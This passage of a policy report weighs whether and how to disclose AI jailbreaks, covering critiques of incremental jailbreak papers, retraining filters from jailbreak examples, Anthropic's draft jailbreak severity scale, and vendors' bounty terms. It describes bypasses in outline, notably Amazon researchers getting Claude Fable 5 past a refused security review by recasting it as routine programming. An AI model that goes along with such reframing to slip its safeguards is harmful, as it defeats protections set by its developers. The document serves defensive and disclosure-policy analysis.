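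An evaluator can keep the test meaningful by withholding some attacks and regularly replacing the public ones. Outsiders can't fully check a score that rests on withheld attacks, so the evaluator should say how much of the score comes from each set.

### Javier Rando's case against more jailbreak papers

Release is easiest to justify when defenders learn something new from it, but Javier Rando, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, thinks they learn nothing new from most jailbreak papers. Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed for slightly higher scores. A typical paper modifies a known attack and raises its success rate by 5%. Researchers still test models with one of the original automated attacks and largely ignore the slightly improved versions that followed.

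Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. After the first famous paper on exploiting them, the important papers introduced new kinds of exploitation or new defences, and researchers didn't write hundreds of papers on minor variations. Rando wants jailbreak researchers to break defences that their makers call robust, find new kinds of weakness, or study new systems such as agents.

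Rando objects to wasted effort and doesn't ask researchers to keep their attacks secret. The objection still matters when deciding whether to release a paper, because even a small risk can outweigh the benefit of one that teaches defenders almost nothing. A minor variation on a known attack usually gives attackers little as well, since they have the original. The exception is a variation that revives an attack a company has blocked, because it gives attackers a working version again. Rando thinks papers on such variations contribute very little, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

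Rando answered three replies in a version published in ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference. One reply was that authors are poor judges of their own papers' importance, so reviewers should help. Rando agreed, but thought asking authors to reflect was still worthwhile.

Another reply was that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed too, but would rather see those people work on more promising problems. This is a weaker argument for release than it looks, because students can learn by reproducing old attacks in a laboratory without publishing every new variation they find.

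The last reply was that safeguards are improving. Rando accepted that systems are harder to break in practice, but credited most of the progress to closed products with many hidden components. He added that every system had still been broken in some way, and that the secrecy made it harder to tell whether anyone understood the problem better. Rando, Zhang and colleagues develop this point in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), arguing that researchers made slow progress even on simple versions of the problem and that large language models have made the problem worse.

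Later work partly supports Rando's view of minor variations. Dabas et al. (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, found that new jailbreaks could largely be explained as combinations of a few skills from earlier ones. Training a model on varied combinations of those skills made it substantially more resistant to unseen attacks. A company can generate such combinations itself, so a paper that only recombines known techniques helps it little. A paper that adds a new skill is more useful to the company and, for the same reason, to attackers.

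### How much defences improve

Supporters of release also claim that disclosed jailbreaks become training data for better safeguards. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was the most direct early test of this claim. It gave the defender as few as one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attempts per strategy, and the researchers used these to retrain a filter that screens prompts.

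With one example per strategy, the best method cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 240. For variants that the filter hadn't seen, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Most of the gain came from the generated attempts. Without them, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average across both sets, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers generated the maximum number.

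The result is encouraging, but the researchers chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would study the new filter and adapt. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a rapid response only works if the company notices the jailbreak quickly and early failures do little damage. Even a next-day fix would come too late if a single answer could cause a disaster.

Peng and colleagues' experiment supports private disclosure much more than publication. If one example is enough, a researcher can send it privately to the company without giving attackers anything. They also recommend responsible disclosure and bug bounties. Public release adds a benefit only when deployers would not have received the private report or would have ignored it.

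Defenders need a continuing supply of jailbreak examples. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks shared online between February and December 2023, along with 19,650 harmless queries. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged one harmless query in a thousand.

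The detector labelled the new data itself, so after the first month it needed no human help. A company could do the same with prompts from its own traffic, without waiting for a red team to publish. Self-labelling worked because widely shared jailbreaks changed slowly, and it failed on completely new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. That is probably fair for people copying prompts from a website, but not for a skilled attacker.

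More recent evidence comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a filter in commercial use. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has updated the filter largely automatically since April 2026. Its security staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, internal red-teaming, recent papers and security forums. They confirm each threat and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 training samples, check them, and retrain the filter.

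An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. These times start when staff begin work on a known threat, so they exclude the time taken to notice it. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The other was an attack in a language for which the agents wrote poor training data, and the system failed on it twice before staff took over.

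Ming and colleagues also tested the filter on three attacks rebuilt from published papers, none of which they had used in training. The filter's scores rose from 71–82 to 92–97 out of 100, on a scale where missed attacks and blocked harmless messages both lower the score. The attacks belonged to the same broad families as the training examples, so the results show that the filter learned each family but are weaker evidence about how it would handle new families.

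The filter scored 58 on one jailbreak technique at the start, 69 after updates for five other threats, and 97 only after an update for that technique. Defenders apparently still need to learn about each new technique from someone, and Sangfor's sources include papers and forums. Ming and colleagues don't report how many of the 15 threats came from public sources. Some of the threats were ordinary requests, rather than jailbreaks, on harmful subjects that the filter hadn't covered.

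Anthropic's experience shows that a company can also improve its defences without prior publication. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's additional testing found two classes of weakness in its earlier filters. Anthropic replaced those filters with one that judges each answer together with the question. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. At the old rate they would have found about four, so some of the improvement could be luck.

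A later version faced more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, and nobody found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. It flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original system. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Once its fix was ready, Anthropic published an account of the two weaknesses alongside it, so other companies could learn from them.

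Private cooperation has worked between organisations too. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says the team found attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, reported them and worked with both companies on fixes. Both companies are among the best-resourced developers in the world, and both had asked for the tests.

Knowing about a weakness has often not been enough to get it fixed. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness that FAR.AI found in July already had a known defence. Publication can't help much if the remaining problem is that a company hasn't paid for the defence.

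### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on who fixes the flaw. The numbers are invented for illustration and don't estimate the risk of any real toolkit. Suppose that misuse equals the monthly rate of attacks multiplied by the months until a fix:

misuse = attack rate × months until fix

In a hypothetical case, a few attackers already know about a jailbreak and use it against one deployer, causing 1 unit of misuse per month. If everyone who could report the flaw keeps quiet, it lasts the whole year and leads to 1 × 12 = 12 units of misuse. Publication raises the rate to 5 units per month but embarrasses the deployer into fixing the flaw in two months, so the total is 5 × 2 = 10 units, slightly less than if everyone had kept quiet.

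In this example, a second deployer has the same flaw and does not fix it during the year. Both companies receive a private report, but only the first acts on it, again within two months.

| Choice | First deployer | Second deployer | Total misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 1 × 12 = 12 | 1 × 12 = 12 | 24 |
| Publication | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 12 = 60 | 70 |
| Private report | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 12 = 12 | 14 |

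One slow company turns publication from the better choice into by far the worst. Reporting privately is the best choice, even though half the recipients ignore the report, because it leads to one fix without attracting new attackers.

These results depend on the assumptions that attackers already know the flaw, that publication raises the attack rate immediately, and that the rate then stays constant. The calculation also assumes that both deployers are equally attractive targets, that a fix works completely, and that an attacker who loses access to one model doesn't move to the other. It treats all attacks as equally harmful and covers only twelve months.

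The result depends most on how quickly the second deployer fixes the flaw. With the other numbers unchanged, publication is better than secrecy if that fix comes within 2.8 months, and better than a private report if it comes within 0.8 months, or about 24 days. If both companies ignore private reports but respond to publicity within two months, publication produces 20 units and a private report produces 24. The case for publication is therefore strongest when companies are slow to act on private reports but respond quickly to publicity.

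A researcher can also report privately and publish two months later. If the second deployer then fixes the flaw within another two months, the total is 14, the same as for the private report alone. If it still does nothing, the total is 54. The effect of a deadline therefore depends on how the slowest company responds to publicity.

The attack rates could also change the ranking. If the jailbreak is already so widely known that publication attracts no new attackers, publication produces 14 units even if the second deployer leaves the flaw unfixed, which is no worse than the private report. If instead attackers don't know the flaw and would need six months to find it, secrecy produces only 6 units for a single deployer, so publication, at 10, is no longer better.

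Publication leads more people to try the attack, so partial fixes weaken the case for it. If a single deployer's fix leaves more than 4% of attacks working for the remaining ten months, publication results in more misuse than secrecy. Peng and colleagues' best filter cut the success rate to about 0.4% of its original level for familiar attacks and 6.4% for the unseen variants. Assuming that misuse falls in proportion to the success rate, publication would result in 10.2 units of misuse in the first case and 13.2 in the second, compared with 12 for secrecy. Whether publication helps even one deployer could therefore depend on how easily attackers can vary the method.

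If attackers move to whichever model still works, the private report loses its advantage over secrecy. The first deployer's attackers would join those using the second deployer's model, and total misuse would remain at 24, compared with 120 under publication. Some attackers surely would move, though not those who need a capability that only the first model has. A private report that leaves out the weakest company may therefore prevent much less misuse than the table suggests.

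Publication might also teach defenders how to block other jailbreaks, a benefit that the calculation leaves out and that could be large. In the two-deployer example, it would have to prevent more than 46 units of misuse through other jailbreaks for publication to beat secrecy, or more than 56 to beat the private report. Publishing a new class of weakness might prevent that much, but publishing a slight variation on a familiar prompt almost certainly wouldn't.

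A toolkit contains many jailbreaks, so its maker would have to repeat the calculation for each and add the results. Old public techniques would contribute little additional misuse, while a few private ones that work on models from companies slow to fix them could account for most of the total. The maker would also need to weight misuse by severity, because a jailbreak that produces rude jokes and one that produces a correct weapons protocol can have the same attack rate and take equally long to fix.

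## Rating how dangerous a jailbreak is

In June 2026, a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak took Anthropic's newest public model offline for nearly three weeks. Companies and governments had no agreed scale for settling the dispute. Anthropic has since drafted a scale, which a red team could also use to estimate how much more dangerous a method would become if it leaked or the team published it.

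### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general release. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times, and officials had not objected.

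On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat.

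That evening, the government placed both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the controls as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. The government lifted them on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

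The best outside account of Amazon's test comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. Willison (2026), a programmer who followed the episode on his blog, quotes her description. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but cooperated when they presented the work as routine programming. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris told Axios that defenders need this kind of help and that the government had overreacted.

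Anthropic repeated the tasks on other models and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any of the hacking ability that set Mythos apart.

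Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, and Amazon declined to discuss its dealings with the government. But anyone with the report could repeat the comparison on the other models, and Moussouris's reading supports the conclusion. Anthropic's claim that the bypass involved only routine defensive work is less convincing. Its own list of uses that Fable 5 should block includes developing exploits, and Fable 5 had produced an exploit, though one that any recent model could write.

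Anthropic judged the bypass by what the researchers had obtained, while officials seem to have focused on how capable the model was. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On that view, any hole in the safeguards around a Mythos-class model is alarming, whatever the first people to exploit it obtain. A source familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic "overly confident" and said it could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

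Another Fable 5 jailbreak sounds more serious than Amazon's. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for the model, says AISI developed it for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. Without a common scale, it was hard to say how much more serious it was.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to screen requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not publish how many more. Anthropic said that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post does not say that it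 did.

If Anthropic was right about the danger, programmers now put up with more interruptions in exchange for very little safety.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic outlined a severity scale when it announced Fable 5's return, and published a fuller draft within days. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Fortune (2026) reported that the plan also includes a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. The project is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

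Under the draft, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), an assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gets from it, and the other two describe how soon it could cause trouble.

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
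| Breadth | The technique works on only one software flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

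The assessor first scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating, CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic lowers the score if a jailbreak produces many wrong answers along with the right ones, because the attacker then needs the expertise to tell them apart.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different skills. Capability gain depends on how much the jailbreak's output would help someone who already knows about hacking. Ease of weaponization depends on how much someone who already has the technique needs to know about prompting AI models. A jailbreak could therefore help expert hackers a great deal and still be very awkward to use.

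If the capability gain is above zero, the assessor adds up the four scores:

total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability

The total determines whether a jailbreak is rated CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means three, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a CJS-1.

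A jailbreak that is twice as powerful and twice as easy to use should be about four times as dangerous. Adding the scores on the axes has this multiplying effect if each point represents a multiple of the danger. The special rule for zero also fits this reading, because a jailbreak that doesn't increase an attacker's abilities adds no danger, however many people use it.

Finally, the assessor may raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous enough to need its own response, such as a critical new flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when someone combines it with other unfixed ones.

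Anthropic also published example ratings, and *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of them. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, Amazon's bypass would presumably rate CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything it achieved. Anthropic proposed this test less than three weeks after making the same argument in its own defence, which is a reason to involve other people in choosing the comparison. The timing doesn't make the test wrong, and a scale that ignored existing tools would rate a lot of ordinary programming help as dangerous.

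### The same jailbreak at two dates

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate the comparison with existing tools. Log4Shell is a notorious flaw in widely used logging software, and it became public in December 2021. In two of Anthropic's examples, someone jailbreaks a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool or model is assumed to be able to. The capability gain would have been large, so the rating would have been severe.

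The third example is the same jailbreak used today. The model does the same thing as in the first two examples, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. The scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

This fall in the rating doesn't break the rule against lowering it. Under that rule, an assessor can't override the total during an assessment, but a later assessment starts again with the tools available at the time. A CJS rating therefore needs a date. It can go out of date quickly, since the release of a new open-weight model could erase a capability gain.

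The tools that reduced Log4Shell's capability gain also helped defenders, because once every scanner could find the flaw, companies could look for it on their own systems and patch it. A jailbreak's rating would also fall if a rival company released an equally capable model with poor safeguards, but defenders would be no safer, because the rating would have fallen only because attackers had an alternative.

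It is also unclear whether a rival model counts as an existing tool if someone has to jailbreak it first. Anthropic said that the other models found Amazon's flaws without any bypass, so the problem didn't arise in June. It would arise if the only alternative were a model that an attacker could jailbreak for $58, the average cost that FAR.AI reported for Grok 4.5. Counting that model would let one company's weak safeguards lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks on its competitors' models.

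### The same jailbreak before and after publication

Publication affects the rating through discoverability, which scores zero while a trusted reporter keeps a technique confidential and the maximum once it is public. The table shows one imaginary jailbreak at both stages. It assumes that every axis runs from 0 to 4 and that the four levels above zero cover equal ranges (1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16). These ranges and the scores are invented, so Anthropic's point system could divide the levels differently.

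| Form | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 | CJS-2 |
| Published description | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 11 | CJS-3 |
| Published tool | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 | CJS-4 |

The description raises only discoverability, because an attacker who reads it still has to do the difficult prompting. The tool also raises ease of weaponization, because the software handles the prompting and retries. In this example, the researcher's choice of what to publish turns a medium jailbreak into a critical one, even though the model and the method stay the same. The gap between the last two rows may be smaller in practice, because coding agents can now rebuild many attacks from a paper in under an hour.

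A red team considering publication should therefore use the rating the jailbreak would have once published. The confidential rating is not evidence that publication is safe, since it is low partly because the jailbreak is unpublished. It is also a poor guide to how securely the method needs to be stored, because a thief who posted the method online would raise its discoverability from zero to the maximum in a day.

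If the company had blocked the method before publication, the rating would have stayed at CJS-0, because the method would no longer help an attacker on that model. The method could still rate CJS-4 on another company's model.

Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how quickly to respond, which gives researchers an incentive to publish jailbreaks. Reporting a jailbreak and promising to keep it secret lowers its rating and may delay the response, while posting it online raises the rating. A company could avoid this by basing its deadlines on the rating the jailbreak would have if it leaked.

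Discoverability also combines how hard a jailbreak is to find with how widely it is known. A jailbreak may be secret because it is very hard to find, or because the one person known to have found it has kept it private. The draft gives zero in both cases, but it also gives the top score to any jailbreak so easy to find that it might as well be public. An easy jailbreak in a confidential report therefore qualifies for both scores. Measuring the cost of finding it would help raters choose between them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI put that cost at under $300 for two of the four models it tested, which is low enough that keeping a report confidential offers little protection.

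The rating is most sensitive to whether the capability gain is scored as zero or slightly more. On the invented scale, a public jailbreak that scores 4 on each of the other three axes is CJS-0 if its capability gain is zero, but CJS-4, with a total of 13, if the gain is 1. Anthropic's real point values may make the jump smaller, but some jump is unavoidable when one score can end the calculation. The June dispute was largely about this question, so the scale wouldn't necessarily have resolved it, but both sides would at least have known which experiment to run.

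### Who does the scoring

A company that rates jailbreaks of its own models has reasons to rate them low. Anthropic knows that a critical rating might alarm customers or lead the government to suspend a product. The rule against lowering the final level does little to prevent underrating, because the company can still give low scores on the individual axes and chooses which other models to compare with its own.

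Resilient Cyber argues that the scale should move from the companies whose models it rates to an established standards group, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 and covers problems such as poisoned training data as well as jailbreaks. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased. The project's other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the move would reduce the companies' influence without removing it.

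CNAS wants the government to do the rating. It recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, and test them on models from across the industry. These tests would provide an independent version of the comparison that Anthropic ran itself. Government assessors would have their own biases, though. Axios describes the suspension as part of a long-running battle between the administration and Anthropic, and the company said in a 12 June statement, quoted by Willison, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

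CNAS also proposes its own four axes. Two of them, "universality" and "unlocks", correspond roughly to breadth and capability gain. "Diffusion" covers how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. It distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a working prompt, which would help a red team decide how much of its work to release. "Depth" covers whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an AI agent, and has no counterpart in Anthropic's draft. CNAS doesn't combine the four into a single number, so two assessors could agree on every axis and still disagree about how to respond.

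The most recent proposal comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that rates a jailbreak by what an attacker gains from it, how widely it works and how little effort it takes to use. These criteria closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's July draft. A shared scale would make it less likely that each company invents its own, but the raters would still work for, or with, the companies that make the models.

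CVSS shows that a widely accepted severity score can still be a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber recounts that US government agencies spent years setting repair deadlines by CVSS score, even though research had found that fixing flaws by score alone worked no better than choosing them at random. The scores measured how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone was exploiting it or whether the affected machine mattered. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced the score-based deadlines with a method that accounts for these factors.

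Anthropic's draft has some of the same limits. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do much less damage than a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers, but the draft would give the same technique the same score on all four axes in both cases. Deployers would have to adjust the score themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never did with CVSS. Anthropic does consider active attacks in its response plan. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and it promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms one.

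### Biological and chemical jailbreaks

Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks, and nobody appears to have published an equally detailed one for biological or chemical weapons. Adapting it would take more than changing the examples. Anthropic measures capability gain against scanners, public exploit frameworks and other models, all of which an assessor can run in an afternoon. But an assessor would need scarce experts, and perhaps laboratory trials, to find out whether an answer brings someone closer to a biological weapon than textbooks and journals already do.

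Breadth may also matter less in biology, where one correct answer to the right question could be enough to cause a catastrophe. By contrast, a hacker with a technique that works on only one flaw will probably need another before long, and Anthropic scores such a technique at zero. An assessor could raise the final level for a narrow biology jailbreak, but a scale that regularly needed such exceptions would be a poor fit for biology.

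The Log4Shell reasoning applies least well to biology. Scanners that find a software flaw help people repair it, but making a dangerous protocol easier to find leads to no comparable repair. A biological jailbreak could fall to CJS-0 simply because the information had leaked elsewhere. That rating would fairly reflect how little the jailbreak added, but it would badly understate the danger.

Some existing measures cover these subjects less directly. CNAS's axes apply to any kind of harm. 0DIN sorts hundreds of bounty submissions a month with its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, another score inspired by CVSS. It has added seven attributes to the framework for kinds of harm the score previously missed. FAR.AI's prices cover chemical, biological and cyber misuse, but they measure a model's safeguards as a whole rather than any one jailbreak.

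Without such a scale, companies still have to decide how strict their biology filters should be. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that a new version of its filters had cut the number of biology questions redirected from Fable 5 to a weaker model by about 85%. People with everyday questions about health or coursework should get most of the benefit. If someone finds a way past the new filters, Anthropic and the government will again have to judge its severity case by case.

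### Scoring a whole toolkit

An assessor using Anthropic's scale rates one technique at a time, but a toolkit's danger comes largely from combining techniques. Many of the 67 techniques in FAR.AI's toolkit would rate low alone because they are old, public and widely blocked. Yet most of the combinations that FAR.AI's red-teamer chose were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. An assessor who added up the 67 ratings, or took the highest, would miss the danger of these combinations.

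Anthropic's provision for jailbreaks that are more dangerous when combined would let an assessor raise the rating, but it doesn't specify by how much. It would be more systematic to rate the toolkit's most effective known combination of jailbreaks against each major model, as if the toolkit were already public. Ease of weaponization would usually score high, because the software is built to automate the work. Capability gain would vary most, because the same combination might enable expert-level hacking on one model and nothing new on another.

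Even then, the rating would depend on who searched for the best combination and for how long. FAR.AI's random search succeeded far less often than its red-teamer did, so a maker that relied on random testing could easily underrate its own toolkit. A toolkit that writes new prompts is even harder to rate, because its maker can score only the jailbreaks found so far. A buyer or thief could connect it to a stronger attacking model and find others.

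## Reporting a jailbreak to the companies affected

A red team that finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has no single place to report it, and the companies differ in whether they accept jailbreaks, what they pay and whom else they let the team tell. For example, a team might find that a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for such findings through private programmes that require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The other three exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programmes, so the team can at best use a feedback button or an email address.

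| Channel | Who can report | Confidentiality | Top payment | Telling other vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | NDA on prompts, answers, findings and messages | $50,000 | Not clearly permitted |
| Anthropic, biology | Invited researchers | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix | $25,000 (2025) | Not clearly permitted |
| Anthropic, cyber | Anyone | No NDA, but the researcher coordinates timing with Anthropic | None | Permitted |
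| Google | Anyone, through product feedback | None reported | None | No restriction reported |
| Meta | No dedicated channel | None reported | None | No restriction reported |
| SpaceXAI | Anyone, by email | None reported | None | No restriction reported |

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers problems such as hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent, but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a discrete fix, though many jailbreaks have no such fix. A jailbreak that produces rude language, or facts anyone could find with a search engine, doesn't qualify.

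The team would therefore have to apply to OpenAI's private biology programme. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first entrant to find one prompt that got answers to five test questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing, raised the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. Even a team that already has a working jailbreak must complete these steps before it can share the details, and OpenAI may reject its application.

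The reward is fairly generous compared with OpenAI's bounty for ordinary software flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns a base reward of up to $30,000, and that only an exceptional one can reach $172,000. Pogorelec mentions no change to the rewards for jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's closed biology programme and open cyber programme

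Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes for companies. It asks researchers to report them by email instead, with enough detail to replicate the problem.

Anthropic's paid programme for jailbreaks related to biological and other mass-casualty weapons is private. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), participants got access to unreleased filters and could earn up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said it restricted the programme to invited researchers so it could give them timely feedback. When that round ended in May 2025, the participants moved to a similar programme for Claude Opus 4. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that forbid participants to discuss jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without Anthropic's consent.

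The cyber programme, which Anthropic launched alongside its draft severity scale, has almost the opposite terms. Researchers sign no NDA, can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies and can publish at an agreed time, but they aren't paid. In late November 2026, Anthropic's announcement still named only Fable 5, so a researcher with a jailbreak for a later model couldn't tell from it whether the programme applied.

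Government pressure may explain the difference, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue. Another, better reason is that a company can patch a software flaw, but a correct weapons protocol stays dangerous after Anthropic has blocked the prompt that produced it. This justifies keeping the model's answers secret permanently, but not requiring a researcher to get permission to say, a year after the fix, that the safeguards once failed.

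In November 2025, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered, in addition to the email address, a form on which anyone could submit a universal jailbreak concerning biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to report a biological jailbreak safely is therefore too strong in Anthropic's case. But a researcher who uses either route has little idea what will happen next. Anthropic promises to acknowledge ordinary vulnerability reports within three business days, but doesn't clearly extend that promise to jailbreaks.

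The team would also want to know whether it could warn the other four companies. In its public bounty rules, Anthropic says researchers are free to report similar flaws in other organisations' services and that it will "never attempt to restrict such disclosures". In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), it asks researchers to report separately to each affected organisation. Both documents prohibit researchers from revealing a flaw's existence to a third party without Anthropic's written confirmation that they may. A cautious team could probably follow both the reporting and confidentiality rules by telling Google about the flaw in Gemini without mentioning Claude. But Anthropic wrote these promises for software vulnerabilities, and the terms of its private biology programme are much stricter.

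### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google has a dedicated bounty program for flaws in its AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program excludes jailbreaks, although Google encourages people to report them by other means. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those means, they could either give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it was illegal in their country. Neither option let them describe how they had obtained the answer, and the thumbs-down produced no acknowledgement.

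Google says it excludes such problems because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. This reasoning has some merit, since a bounty works best when an engineer can reproduce a flaw, fix it and close the case. A company would soon regret paying for every rewording of an old jailbreak. An earlier rule also kept out trivial cases by excluding harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools (Google, 2023). This is much the same test as the capability gain in Anthropic's severity scale.

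These are arguments against paying for most jailbreaks, but a company should still have a proper inbox for the serious ones, because it needs to know about a dangerous flaw even if the full repair will take years. Google could accept reports without payment, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks.

SpaceXAI's bounty rules direct people with "model issues" to a safety email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included screenshots of several harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. This was about as serious as a report can be, though one unanswered email isn't enough to judge how SpaceXAI treats reports in general.

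Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its bounty. They found concrete reporting routes only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Personal contacts help at some companies. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and knows people at others. These companies listen to its reports, but they still dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. A university group without those contacts would presumably do worse.

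### The argument over confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a company needs time to fix a jailbreak before the public hears about it, but they object to non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) that last after the fix. During a traditional software embargo, the finder could still warn other affected parties in private. An indefinite NDA removes the disclosure deadline, which is the finder's main means of getting a slow company to act.

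Private reporting also hides the size of the problem from policymakers. If every serious jailbreak goes into a private programme, nobody outside the companies can count them or measure how long the fixes took. The companies grade the reports themselves, often against criteria they don't publish.

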